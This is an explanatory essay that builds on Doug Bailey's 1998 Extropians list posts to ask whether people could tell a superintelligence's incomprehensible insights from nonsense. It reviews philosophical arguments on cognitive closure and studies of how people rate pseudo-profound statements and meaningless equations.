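# Telling superhuman insight from nonsense when neither can be tested

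## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. Such a mind would raise a problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. If it made a claim that no human could follow, people would want to know whether the claim was a deep truth or nonsense. In September 1998, Doug Bailey argued that they probably could not find out. He was writing on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to carry human abilities past their biological limits. He thought that the highest kind of knowledge and plain "bunk" would both fail scientific testing, and that the two failures would look alike.

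Nonsense here means output with no true or useful content, whether it comes from error, malfunction or invention. Understanding a claim means grasping why it is true well enough to explain it and use it elsewhere. Validating a claim means getting good evidence that it is true, with or without understanding it. Much of the dispute is about whether people can validate what they do not understand.

Scientists test a claim through its consequences. They derive a prediction that would probably be wrong if the claim were false, then compare it with what they observe. A failed prediction counts against the claim, the instrument, or some assumption used to derive the prediction. A prediction that comes true, and does so again when others test it, raises confidence in the claim but never proves it. When Bailey wrote of proving a claim valid, he can therefore only have meant supporting it well. A test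 requires a consequence that people can observe, the means to observe it, and observers who can recognise the predicted result.

### Faster minds and better minds

Seven weeks before Bailey's main post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, sent the list a short entry titled *FAQ: superintelligence* (Bostrom, 1998). *FAQ: superintelligence* left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would run on (a computer, a network, a human brain with extra circuitry), and described two kinds. A weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster, such as a human mind copied onto a computer. It would have more thoughts per hour than a person, but they would still be human sorts of thoughts. A strong superintelligence is also better in kind. Bostrom wrote that speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not produce the equivalent of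 a human brain, and that some people suspect a strong superintelligence would compare to humans as humans compare to the sped-up dog. He added that the line between the two kinds might not be clear-cut.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used both the distinction and the dog example five years earlier, in his essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The "singularity" is the point at which minds greater than human ones drive progress and old ways of forecasting stop working. Vinge called the two kinds of mind "weak" and "strong superhumanity", and wondered whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. Bailey knew the idea by January 1998, when Charlie Stross explained it to him in *Re: (Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future* (Stross, 1998). Stross added that a weak superintelligence has so much thinking time that it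 will probably build a strong one, if a strong one is possible at all. This makes Bailey's later puzzle less artificial, because people who had been following a fast but human-like mind might find that its output had become baffling, and would have to decide whether it had become strongly superhuman or broken down.

### The exchange of September 1998

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) used the Extropians list to debate Vinge's essay from 6 to 19 September. In his first post, *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, sent during that debate on 14 September, Bailey (1998) asked whether a superintelligence would reach more milestones than humans or only reach the same ones sooner. He imagined one in a room in 1600 with the works of Brahe, Galileo and Copernicus. It would have to invent calculus, find Newton's laws and then work out general relativity, and it would probably finish before 1915,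 when Einstein did. But humans got there too. If the machine had explained relativity to Newton and his friends, they might have called it nonsense or blasphemy, but Bailey thought someone would eventually "get it". He could not name one insight that humans would never fathom given time and coaching. He recognised that this proved little, because people might not even be able to identify a feat that far beyond human minds.

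In the same post, Bailey reversed the comparison. A Roman philosopher who saw the list's members multiply 90-digit numbers instantly on their laptops might well conclude that they were superintelligent. Bailey took this to suggest that much of what looks like a superior mind is accumulated knowledge. Bostrom (1998) replied the same evening in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*. He repeated the dog example and contrasted it with the argument that humans could in principle simulate any computable mind step by step. In response to the Roman example, he distinguished what a person has learned from their raw ability to think. He argued that a gifted Roman child who grew up today could do what people today can do, but that no amount of schooling would make a present-day human as capable as a superintelligence.

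The next day, under the same subject line, Allsop (1998) objected to the dog example. Allsop argued that random chemistry on the early Earth was far less intelligent than any dog, yet it produced both dogs and humans because it had aeons and ran enormous numbers of reactions in parallel. If a dog's DNA counts as part of its intelligence, then dogs too may eventually accomplish whatever humans can. But this changes the example, because a lineage evolving over millions of years is no longer one dog's brain running at high speed. Still, Allsop showed that the verdict on the dog depends on what one holds fixed over time, which is a reason to take Bostrom's warning about the blurred line seriously.

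On 17 September, Bailey (1998), in *Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue*, moved the question from minds to knowledge. He now argued that whether a superintelligence can be strong depends on whether any knowledge is forever out of human reach. In this report, "strong knowledge" means true knowledge that humans could never grasp, however long they worked. Bailey asked how anyone could tell a strong superintelligence from a weak one that "has lost its marbles" if the sign of a strong one is its grasp of strong knowledge, which humans cannot appreciate. He saw only two responses, both based on faith. People could assume that the machine knew what it was doing, or they could declare that it had gone nuts. He also noted that it would be hard to tell knowledge that is forever beyond people from knowledge that another two hundred years of science would put within reach.

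Dennis Roberts (1998), replying on 22 September, agreed that the problem was real. He compared it to explaining blue to a blind person, because he thought minds differ more in the quality of their perception than in how many facts they hold. The comparison helps Bailey less than Roberts supposed, because a blind person can learn that sighted people perceive something without learning what blue is like. The blind person can use cards with hidden marks to establish that sighted people sort blue from red the same way every time.

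Allen Smith, another member of the list, objected that an idea that works is sound, regardless of who can explain it. Bailey (1998) gave the fullest version of the claim in his reply of 25 September, *Re: >H SIs and the Incomprehensibility Issue*. He wrote that the scientific method could not prove either strong knowledge or bunk valid, and that people who applied it would "probably" find both "patently invalid". He also did not expect beauty or internal consistency to help people recognise strong knowledge, because it would be too alien for humans to perceive those qualities in it.

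Bailey used M-theory as an example of weak knowledge that merely looks strong. M-theory, proposed in the 1990s, joins several versions of string theory into one theory in eleven dimensions. In his example, a weak superintelligence might have produced it in 1700. A physicist of the time would probably have thought it complete nonsense at first, then, with work, have found some validity in the mathematics. Bailey took that trace of validity as the sign that the knowledge was weak. The example is awkward for him because no experiment has confirmed M-theory even now, and physicists who favour it do so largely for its mathematical coherence. His model case of knowledge that people can recognise therefore rests on the signs he thought strong knowledge would lack, and physicists still cannot tell from those signs whether M-theory is true.

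When Smith pressed the point about working ideas, Bailey (1998) answered on 28 September, in *Strong SI Knowledge*, that it held only for weak knowledge. Understanding a claim, he wrote in passing, is "a prerequisite to validating it". He also doubted the whole category of strong knowledge. He knew of no evidence that strong superintelligence was possible, and talk of knowledge that we can describe only as totally beyond us reminded him uncomfortably of religious talk about divine minds. Others on the list had similar doubts. In July Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had written that enough humans with enough time could understand "just about anything important". But Bailey did not think his doubts settled the matter, because people could not recognise evidence for strong knowledge even if it existed, and he closed by asking again how anyone would ever know.

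### The argument in steps

Bailey never set his reasoning out in order. Put together from the posts of 17, 25 and 28 September, it runs as follows.

1. Strong knowledge is true knowledge that humans could never grasp, however long they worked.
2. People must understand a claim before they can validate it.
3. So people can never validate strong knowledge.
4. People cannot validate nonsense either, since there is no truth in it to find evidence for.
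5. When people apply the scientific method to a claim that they cannot validate, they will probably judge it invalid.
6. Strong knowledge has no other mark, such as beauty or consistency, by which humans could recognise it.
7. So people cannot tell strong knowledge from nonsense, or a strong superintelligence from a weak one that has broken down.

The argument depends most on premise 2, that humans must understand a claim to validate it. Without this premise, humans who cannot grasp a claim might still collect excellent evidence that it is true.

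Bailey partly obscured this dependence by defining strong knowledge in two ways. Sometimes it is knowledge that humans cannot grasp. In the post of 17 September it is also beyond human "recognition, inference, deduction and modelling", and people cannot appreciate its validity "by definition". Under this second definition the conclusion follows without premise 2, but it amounts to little more than the statement that people cannot recognise whatever they cannot recognise. Any apparent counterexample is reclassified as weak knowledge, as M-theory was. The interesting claim uses the first definition and could be false. It is that if humans cannot grasp something, they also cannot find out whether it is true.

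There are everyday reasons to suspect that the claim is wrong. Grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess engine ranks one move above another, but they play the move anyway. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on science done by AI, says people trust the move "because the engine wins". The essay also warns of a future science that predicts experiments superbly but that nobody understands. That warning makes sense only if people can confirm that a theory predicts well without understanding it, which Bailey denied. Chess is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what a win is and the game ends within hours.

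Ten days before Bailey raised his puzzle, Hal Finney, a member of the same list, took up the common comparison of humans before a superior mind with insects before humans. In *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?* (Finney, 1998), he pointed out that butterflies deal with people fairly well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and it is right often enough to survive, though it understands nothing of human society. By the same reasoning, people might predict some of what a superior mind will do without following its thoughts. This does not refute premise 2, because predicting what a mind will do falls short of validating what it claims. But it shows that a limited creature can have a partial but accurate model of something it could never understand.

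### No verdict and a bad verdict

Premise 5 is weaker than premise 2, and we can test it immediately. Bailey moved within two sentences from the thought that people cannot prove strong knowledge valid to the thought that they will probably judge it invalid. These outcomes are different, because a test can be passed, failed, or impossible to start. If a claim has no observable consequences, or nobody can work out what they are, there is no prediction to compare with the world, and the method gives no verdict.

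For a claim to fail a test, somebody must derive a prediction from it and see the prediction turn out wrong. Strong knowledge is true by definition, and true claims do not have false consequences, so it could fail only through a mistake in the testing. In a fair test it would pass or yield no verdict.

Bailey could answer that mistakes are to be expected, because people would translate the alien claim into their own terms, garble it, and derive something false that it never implied. This is plausible, and something like it happens between human specialists in neighbouring fields. Yet the failure would only show that the garbled version is wrong, and careful people who know they don't understand a claim also know not to trust what they derive from it. Readers may also dismiss what they can't follow because most incomprehensible material they see is worthless. That can be a sensible way to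 manage limited attention, but it means judging a claim by the usual quality of such material before testing it.

Suppose, then, that only the modest half of Bailey's statement is right, and people cannot prove strong knowledge valid. His argument loses two things.

The first is its prediction that people will make systematic errors. People who judged strong knowledge invalid would hold false beliefs about it, whereas people who cannot tell whether it is valid are only ignorant, and can still suspend judgement or look for other kinds of evidence.

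The argument is also weaker because strong knowledge and nonsense are only partly alike. Much nonsense has checkable consequences that turn out to be false, as when a wonder drug does nothing or a bridge falls down. Fair tests can tell this kind of nonsense from strong knowledge, which would pass them. Only nonsense that no test exposes remains hard to tell from strong knowledge.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose people receive 1,000 claims that they cannot follow, of which 10 are strong knowledge and 990 are nonsense. If testing gives the same result for every claim, as Bailey expected, the chance that any one claim is strong knowledge stays at 1 percent. Now suppose 60 percent of the nonsense claims have a consequence that people can check and find false, while the strong knowledge yields no verdict. Testing removes 594 claims and leaves 406, of which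 10 are strong knowledge, so the chance rises to about 2.5 percent. "No verdict" has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, meaning that it is two and a half times as probable for strong knowledge as for nonsense. A chance of one in forty is not enough to act on without further reason, but testing has helped distinguish the two kinds of claim without anyone having to understand them. The gain disappears if the source of the nonsense learns to avoid checkable statements, because then the nonsense yields no verdict either.

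### How a claim can escape testing

A claim can be beyond the scientific method for several reasons, and people's situation depends on which one applies. Bailey wrote as if these cases were all the same.

There may be no test at all, because the claim has no consequence that any human could observe. This is the purest form of what Bailey had in mind, and also the form in which the answer matters least for practice, since a claim that makes no observable difference to anyone cannot help or harm them through its truth. (They can still be harmed by what they do because they believe it.)

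In other cases a test exists, but it would take too much time or money, or be too dangerous to run even once. A treatment for ageing might show its side effects only after forty years. A claim about physics at the Planck length, the scale at which Bailey supposed that a superintelligence might one day do engineering, might need an accelerator that nobody can build. These obstacles have nothing to do with the limits of human understanding. They also affect claims that people understand perfectly well, and they can shrink as instruments improve. Bailey's Roman philosopher was in this position with the 90-digit products, which he could have checked by hand if he had been willing to take the time.

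In the strangest route, people can run the test but could not recognise success. Bailey touched on this in his first post, when he supposed that a feat might be so far beyond human minds that nobody could identify it as a feat. David Manheim has recently restated the problem. He imagines a superintelligence that writes brilliantly structured music which sounds like static to people, so that they cannot say whether it is "genius or gibberish". Like Bailey, he is unsure whether such heights of ability exist. People can play the piece as often as they like, but they have no standard of success that they can apply. The difficulty is most serious where the aim is hard to state, as in art or advice on how to live. When people can state the aim in advance in their own terms (the patient recovers, the engine wins), they can recognise success however strange the means.

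Bailey doubts that strong knowledge exists, but this sorting also shows why his problem remains even if he is right. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a study of how the internal workings of language models may differ from human thought, distinguishes concepts that humans cannot represent from ideas that they were unlikely to formulate but can understand once they see them. Only the first kind would count as strong knowledge. But an idea of the second kind may still take decades to explain. Until someone has explained it, the people who must decide what to do with it are in the same position as the eighteenth-century physicist with M-theory, and they understand it no better than they would a concept that humans can never grasp.

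### Two ways to be wrong

The two responses that Bailey described on 17 September risk opposite mistakes. Trusting the machine because it is a superintelligence risks false acceptance (taking nonsense for insight), while declaring that it has gone nuts risks false rejection (taking insight for nonsense). False acceptance can lead people to take a useless drug or build on an invalid theorem. False rejection can leave a cure unused, and it is harder to notice because people seldom learn what a discarded idea would have done for them.

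People can avoid accepting nonsense by rejecting every claim, or avoid rejecting insights by accepting every claim. If Bailey is right that nothing separates insight from nonsense, they can reduce one mistake only by making more of the other. Suppose they accept 30 percent of the claims they cannot follow. With nothing to guide the choice, they will accept 30 percent of the nonsense and reject 70 percent of the insights. These two error rates add up to 100 percent whatever share of the claims they accept. To lower the total, people need some observation that turns out differently for insight than for nonsense, and Bailey claims that no such observation exists for strong knowledge.

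## Could there be knowledge that humans can never grasp?

Bailey was unsure that strong knowledge exists, and Bostrom and Hanson gave reasons to think it does not. Several philosophers had already argued that it does, holding that the human mind has built-in limits that no amount of effort will remove.

### Running a superior mind by hand

Bostrom's argument that humans could simulate any computable mind rests on the logician Alonzo Church's thesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to simple rules. If a strong superintelligence is computable, people with pencils and paper could follow its program one step at a time. Bostrom concluded that, given enough time and resources, humans could do everything it could.

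Church's thesis does not by itself establish that every mind is computable. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, openly made that further assumption, setting aside the physicist Roger Penrose's argument against it. The assumption is fairly safe for a superintelligence that runs on an ordinary digital computer.

*Genius dogs* also gives the best reason to doubt that the simulation tells us much about understanding. Bostrom imagined training twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing a paw, which is enough to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. He then imagined copying their brains into an enormous computer and having them run the program of a genius. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the system uses the answer that most of them give. The system as a whole then performs feats of genius. But the poodles would not grasp general relativity by carrying out the steps that led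 to it, so following the steps is not enough to grasp the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) made the objection within hours, in *Re: Genius dogs*. He wrote that the program is intelligent, and that it makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the operations. He thought Bostrom had looked for the intelligence in the wrong place, as the philosopher John Searle had before him. Searle had imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because both sides agree that the man does not understand Chinese.

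Suppose a superior mind runs on a computer that performs 10^16 steps a second, and it reaches an insight in one second. A clerk who does one step a second without rest would need about 320 million years to reproduce that work. Bailey had asked about billions of people, and eight billion could finish in about two weeks if the work divided perfectly among them. But many computations can't be divided this way, because each step needs the result of the step before. Even with perfect division, eight billion people would need about 1.25 million years to reproduce one year of the computer's work.

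Mistakes are a smaller obstacle. A clerk who makes one mistake every thousand steps would make about ten trillion over the whole computation. If thirteen such clerks each did every step independently and they used the majority answer, they would probably finish without a wrong step.

The argument shows that if a superintelligence is computable, humans could produce any sentence, design or proof that it could, given an enormous amount of time. It does not show that anyone would understand the result. Each clerk would know that a certain symbol follows another, and could work for 320 million years without learning what the computation was about. The simulation also doesn't help separate insight from nonsense, because the clerks would reproduce the output of a malfunctioning machine just as faithfully. Bostrom conceded that a superintelligence might have so much more processing power than humans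 that calling it qualitatively superior would be the least misleading description.

### Are people general enough to understand anything?

In his July post, Hanson was replying to Damien Sullivan, who found the idea of a "magical" superintelligence slightly incoherent. Sullivan complained that its believers use Church's thesis to argue that a computer could think, then suppose that the thinking computer does something no Turing machine can do. Hanson added that the sciences of mind already have many useful concepts for sorting the minds of humans, animals and computers. If people were to a superintelligence as ants are to people, he argued, all of those concepts would miss what was important. He accepted that nobody could work out how every possible mind would interact with every other, and that predictions become hazy. But he thought this was the ordinary difficulty of working out details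 with existing concepts.

Sullivan's complaint is hasty, because a mind could be far better than ours without computing anything a Turing machine can't. Human brains use only a tiny part of what Turing machines can do. Dogs and people are presumably both computable, yet the difference between them is large.

The physicist David Deutsch has since defended a stronger version of Hanson's view that people can understand whatever is important. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds may be faster or remember more, but people can make up the difference with technology. Deutsch thinks that to claim a truth is beyond people even with such help is in effect to appeal to the supernatural.

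Deutsch's case depends on the step from computing to explaining. Alan Turing proved that a single Turing machine can imitate every other. Nobody has proved anything comparable about explanations, such as that a mind able to grasp some of them can grasp them all given enough memory and time. The success of science is evidence for Deutsch's view, since people now understand stars and atoms, which their ancestors never needed to understand. But this evidence is inductive and comes only from problems that people have managed to solve.

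### Limits built into the mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for the kind of limit that Deutsch denies. A kind of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to understand that theory, as a dog's mind is closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn believes that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans will never reach. He suggests that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and that consciousness does not arise from the brain in that way.

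Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report two broader arguments for closure. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that natural selection tends not to produce abilities that organisms don't need, and our ancestors didn't need to be able to understand the whole universe. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that every finite thinking system has an internal structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. Fodor's argument would also apply to a superintelligence, though its limits could differ from ours.

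*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes an example from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), in which some people's mental age stays at nine for life. Other people can conceive truths that they never can, so there might also be minds that can conceive truths we never can. This is a better comparison than the dog, because Hanson or Deutsch can answer the dog example by saying that humans crossed a threshold when they acquired language, after which they could grasp anything. A nine-year-old has language, yet many truths seem to stay out of reach for someone whose mind never develops further.

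Deutsch could reply that these people lack only memory and speed, and that technology could one day supply both. This may not settle the question, because on Edward's reading of Nagel, a person who needs dramatically better mental faculties to conceive of something is no longer one of "us" after gaining them. Nagel and Deutsch could therefore agree about what would happen to the improved person and still disagree about whether a human had understood.

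### Strange ideas and unreachable ones

McGinn's main evidence for closure is bewilderment. When he thinks about how grey matter could produce experience, "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that he has confused two kinds of failure. In representational closure, people can never produce the true theory of something. In psychological closure, they can never intuitively grasp the theory, even if they have it in front of them. McGinn wants to establish representational closure, but his bewilderment is evidence only of psychological closure.

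People can work with ideas they can't picture. Physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, yet few people can picture a particle in two places at once. Boudry and colleagues give another example, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can visualise one as they visualise a cube, but its properties follow from simple rules. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, from four for a square to eight for a cube and sixteen for a tesseract. Four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract, and each edge joins two corners, so it has 32 edges.

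A mathematician who can derive and explain all this understands tesseracts in the sense that matters for Bailey's question. To count as strong knowledge, an idea would have to be one that people could not explain or work with however long they tried, so being very strange is not enough. Vlerick and Boudry add that a careful scientist may judge a theory correct because it came out of thorough testing, without feeling that she grasps it. If so, Bailey's premise that people must understand a claim before they can validate it needs at least some qualification, because validation does not require an intuitive grasp.

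Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that refuting McGinn's argument does not show that nothing is closed to humans. Their later paper with Edis puts the burden of proof on the pessimist. People rarely think unaided. Writing extends their memory, and mathematical notation lets them reason about things they cannot picture. X-ray film and Geiger counters turn processes that people cannot sense into signals that they can. Scientists also divide the labour. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but Boudry and colleagues think that the scientific community does. Metaphors can also build on one another. Newton explained the orbits of planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the orbits of planets to explain the atom. Anyone who declares a problem forever closed must therefore show that no combination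 of such aids, including those not yet invented, would help.

Boudry and colleagues show how badly a confident pessimist can go wrong by imagining alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because human brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. They were wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues suspect that if human knowledge has limits, reaching them will feel like sinking into a swamp, where each further step takes more effort, rather than hitting a wall.

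The anthropologists are a good warning against confidence, but Boudry and colleagues picked this success in hindsight. If some truths are closed to humans, the history of science won't include them. It is also unclear what counts as an aid. Boudry and colleagues include computers, which do most of the calculation in climate models. Scientists who built such a model can explain what each part of it does. But suppose a machine works out the whole explanation internally and gives people only the conclusion. They are then in much the same position as the clerk with his pencil, and owning the machine would be an odd reason to credit them with understanding.

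### Explanations that are too big

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an advanced AI will make some decisions for which it cannot give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that some accurate explanations will be beyond any human's complete understanding. He gives the example of a mortgage lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. An explanation that cited only the two most important facts would misdescribe the decision, because the other 98 also counted, while a list of all hundred with their weights would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone understand the decision.

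To show that the problem is one of principle, Yampolskiy treats explanation as a kind of compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model. Some data cannot be compressed without loss. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so the eight cannot each have a different shorter code. The same is true for strings of any length.

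This is correct, but it shows only that some strings have no shorter description, and leaves open whether an AI's decisions are among them. Incompressible data need not contain anything deep. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be described much more briefly, yet there is nothing in it to understand. Yampolskiy also requires explanations to be completely accurate, which people do not demand elsewhere. An incomplete explanation of a superior mind's idea could still be accurate about the part that people need, much as the butterfly in Finney's example is right to avoid people.

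Yampolskiy also expects people to be unable to grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because no person has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 means only that a person would be about one in 10^23, if the bell curve held that far out.

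Yampolskiy's argument from length is more convincing. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. If the opponent has five legal replies at each turn, the full justification contains about 49 million lines of play. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, day and night, would need more than fifteen years to go through them, even though every line uses only the ordinary rules of chess. A shorter explanation may exist, but it isn't guaranteed. Yampolskiy concedes that this sort of limit holds "in practice", and that given infinite time humans and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class of computer, which brings his conclusion close to Bostrom's.

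He is also mostly concerned with why a machine made its decision, whereas Bailey asked about the truth of its claims. People can understand why a claim is true without understanding how the machine reached it. For example, a network might pick out a useful drug through billions of small calculations that nobody can follow, and chemists might later find a simple reason why the drug works.

### Could anyone recognise thought that nobody can translate?

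The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned an assumption that McGinn and Nagel share, that it makes sense to speak of truths beyond us. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he denied that anyone could make sense of a whole body of thought that we could not translate at all. He was arguing against the idea that different cultures or scientific eras might organise the world in ways that do not translate into one another, but his argument applies equally well to an alien superintelligence.

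Davidson asked what would make something a rival body of thought if we could translate none of it. The best answer he could find was that it would be largely true but not translatable. He then turned to the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires the theory to state, for each sentence of a language, the condition under which that sentence is true. An English theory of truth for German, for example, must imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The words "snow is white" translate the German sentence. Nobody can write such a statement for a sentence that nobody can translate, so Davidson concluded that we have no understanding of truth, as applied to language, apart from translation.

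An interpreter would not help. Davidson imagined a Saturnian, whose language we could translate, claiming to translate Plutonian, which we could not. We would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating at all, and then whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. People would face the same doubts if a weak superintelligence offered to interpret a strong one.

Davidson in a way agrees with Bailey that people could have no grounds for describing wholly alien output as knowledge. But Bailey concluded that people might overlook real insight, while Davidson's view leaves it unclear whether there would be any insight to overlook.

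There are good replies. Tarski's test applies to theories of truth that somebody can state, and if we cannot state one for some language, it does not obviously follow that the language contains no truths. Davidson also allowed that translation can fail in places when it mostly succeeds. A superintelligence that people had built would presumably talk to them about ordinary matters in a human language. They would then have reason to regard it as a thinker, and could suspect that a passage they could not translate also meant something.

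Edward's reply goes further, because it works even if everything true can be stated in a human language. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign. The child asks why, and the players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. They demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests suggest that it never will. The child knows what a king and a move are, so it is not missing any concept. Strong knowledge could likewise be stated in plain English, using only words people know, and still be beyond anyone's ability to follow. Edward uses the example to defend Davidson, who can hold that every truth is translatable and also admit that there may be truths we cannot conceive.

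### Knowledge that arrives too early

None of this establishes that strong knowledge exists. Nagel's comparison makes it plausible, but he could not have given an example, since anything he could explain to his readers would not qualify. Deutsch may be right that people can eventually understand everything. We have much better reason to believe the weaker claim that some knowledge is out of reach in the time people have. Bostrom and Yampolskiy both accept something like this claim, and the swamp that Boudry and colleagues describe would make it true.

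The weaker claim requires only a faster mind, not one that is better in kind. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster than ours would cover two hundred years of science in about ten weeks, if progress were limited by thinking rather than by experiments.

The volume of claims could have the same effect. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 claims a year, and each takes one specialist ten years to understand. Five hundred specialists would understand an average of fifty claims a year. After a decade, nobody would have understood the other 9,500, even though humans are capable of understanding each one.

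Bailey's argument needs only a small change to cover these cases. It has to be about knowledge that humans cannot grasp before they have to decide what to do with it, rather than knowledge they could never grasp. Someone who has to choose a treatment this year gains nothing from the fact that doctors will understand it in 2200. The change makes Bailey's conclusion less bleak in one respect, because people can find out which of the old claims were nonsense once they understand the knowledge. If Bailey was right, they could never do that with strong knowledge.

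## Can people tell insight from nonsense by looking at it?

Bailey thought people could not tell insight from nonsense by looking, since he took any beauty or consistency they could see in an output as a sign that the knowledge was probably only weak. On this view, people who felt that there was something in a baffling text could still conclude at least that they might understand it one day. But that conclusion holds only if the feeling responds to real validity. If random words produce the same feeling, it can't distinguish even weak knowledge from nonsense.

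If a text contradicts itself, part of it is false, whoever wrote it, though it is hard to be sure that two statements really conflict when the terms are unfamiliar. Consistency proves little. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point outside it, while in hyperbolic geometry infinitely many do. The two geometries are equally consistent, but they can't both describe the same space. Beauty is also an unreliable sign of truth. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids between their spheres. The scheme was elegant and roughly fitted the distances, but it was wrong.

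### Random sentences that seem profound

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested whether people find depth in sentences that have none. They took ten sentences from two websites that randomly arrange vague words into grammatical sentences. One of the sites draws its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a writer on spirituality and alternative medicine. A typical sentence is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". They asked 280 undergraduates to think about what each sentence might mean and to rate its profundity from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Only 18 percent of the students gave average ratings below 2, and 27 percent gave average ratings above 3.

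Two later studies added real quotations for comparison. In one, 114 people recruited online rated twenty vague sentences (ten random ones and ten that Chopra had tweeted), ten motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and ten mundane statements. The vague sentences averaged 2.72, the quotations 3.05 and the mundane statements 1.44. In the other, 232 people gave ten random sentences an average of 2.29 and ten quotations an average of 3.13. Readers rated the meaningful quotations higher in both studies, by 0.33 points in the first and 0.84 in the second.

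In both studies, people who did well on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers gave the vague sentences lower ratings. It is less clear that they were better at telling the two kinds of sentences apart. The correlation between reasoning scores and the gap between ratings of the two kinds was 0.23 in the first study and only 0.10 in the second, which was not statistically significant in the full sample.

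Participants rated how profound the sentences were, not whether they were true, and nobody had warned them that some sentences meant nothing. Pennycook and colleagues point out that people may assume that whatever they read in a psychology study is supposed to mean something, so a warning might have improved the results. But the real quotations were in plain language that anyone could understand, an advantage Bailey's readers would lack. People facing a strong superintelligence would have to tell insight from nonsense when they could follow neither. None of the four studies tested this, and it is hard to see why people would do better at it.

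### An equation that means nothing

Educated readers make a similar mistake with mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) recruited 200 Americans online who had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract that described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

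On average, readers rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it contained the equation. The gain depended on their training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Participants varied widely around these averages, with an overall standard deviation of 21 points. The study included only 16 medical graduates, so it provides almost no evidence about medicine. The result for mathematics and science is also compatible with a small gain, because its 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to +3. Still, the overall pattern is plausible. Eriksson cites an earlier experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to laypeople but not to neuroscientists. More general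 experience did not reduce the effect, since participants who had read more than a hundred research reports were affected at least as much as those who had read between ten and a hundred.

Eriksson did not test why the scientists resisted. If they resisted because they could see the equation had no connection to the study, then knowing the subject protected them. In that case, a mathematician reading strong knowledge would be in the same position as the humanities graduates, because no human knows the subject.

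### Why obscurity can look like depth

Dan Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, explains how obscurity, normally a fault, can help a writer whom readers already trust. These readers assume that a difficult passage is worth the effort, so they take its difficulty as a sign that the thought is too deep for plain words. They then work out some interpretation and credit the writer with it, or fail and blame themselves. Sperber argues that the effect can also reinforce itself across a population, because each admirer's respect gives other people a reason to trust the writer, even if none of them has understood anything.

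Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *The Einstein effect*, measured how much a statement's supposed source affects its credibility. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements, crediting one to a scientist and another to a spiritual guru. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on average, although the researchers had predicted no overall difference. The scientist had the advantage in every country, even among very religious people, but the advantage shrank as religiosity rose.

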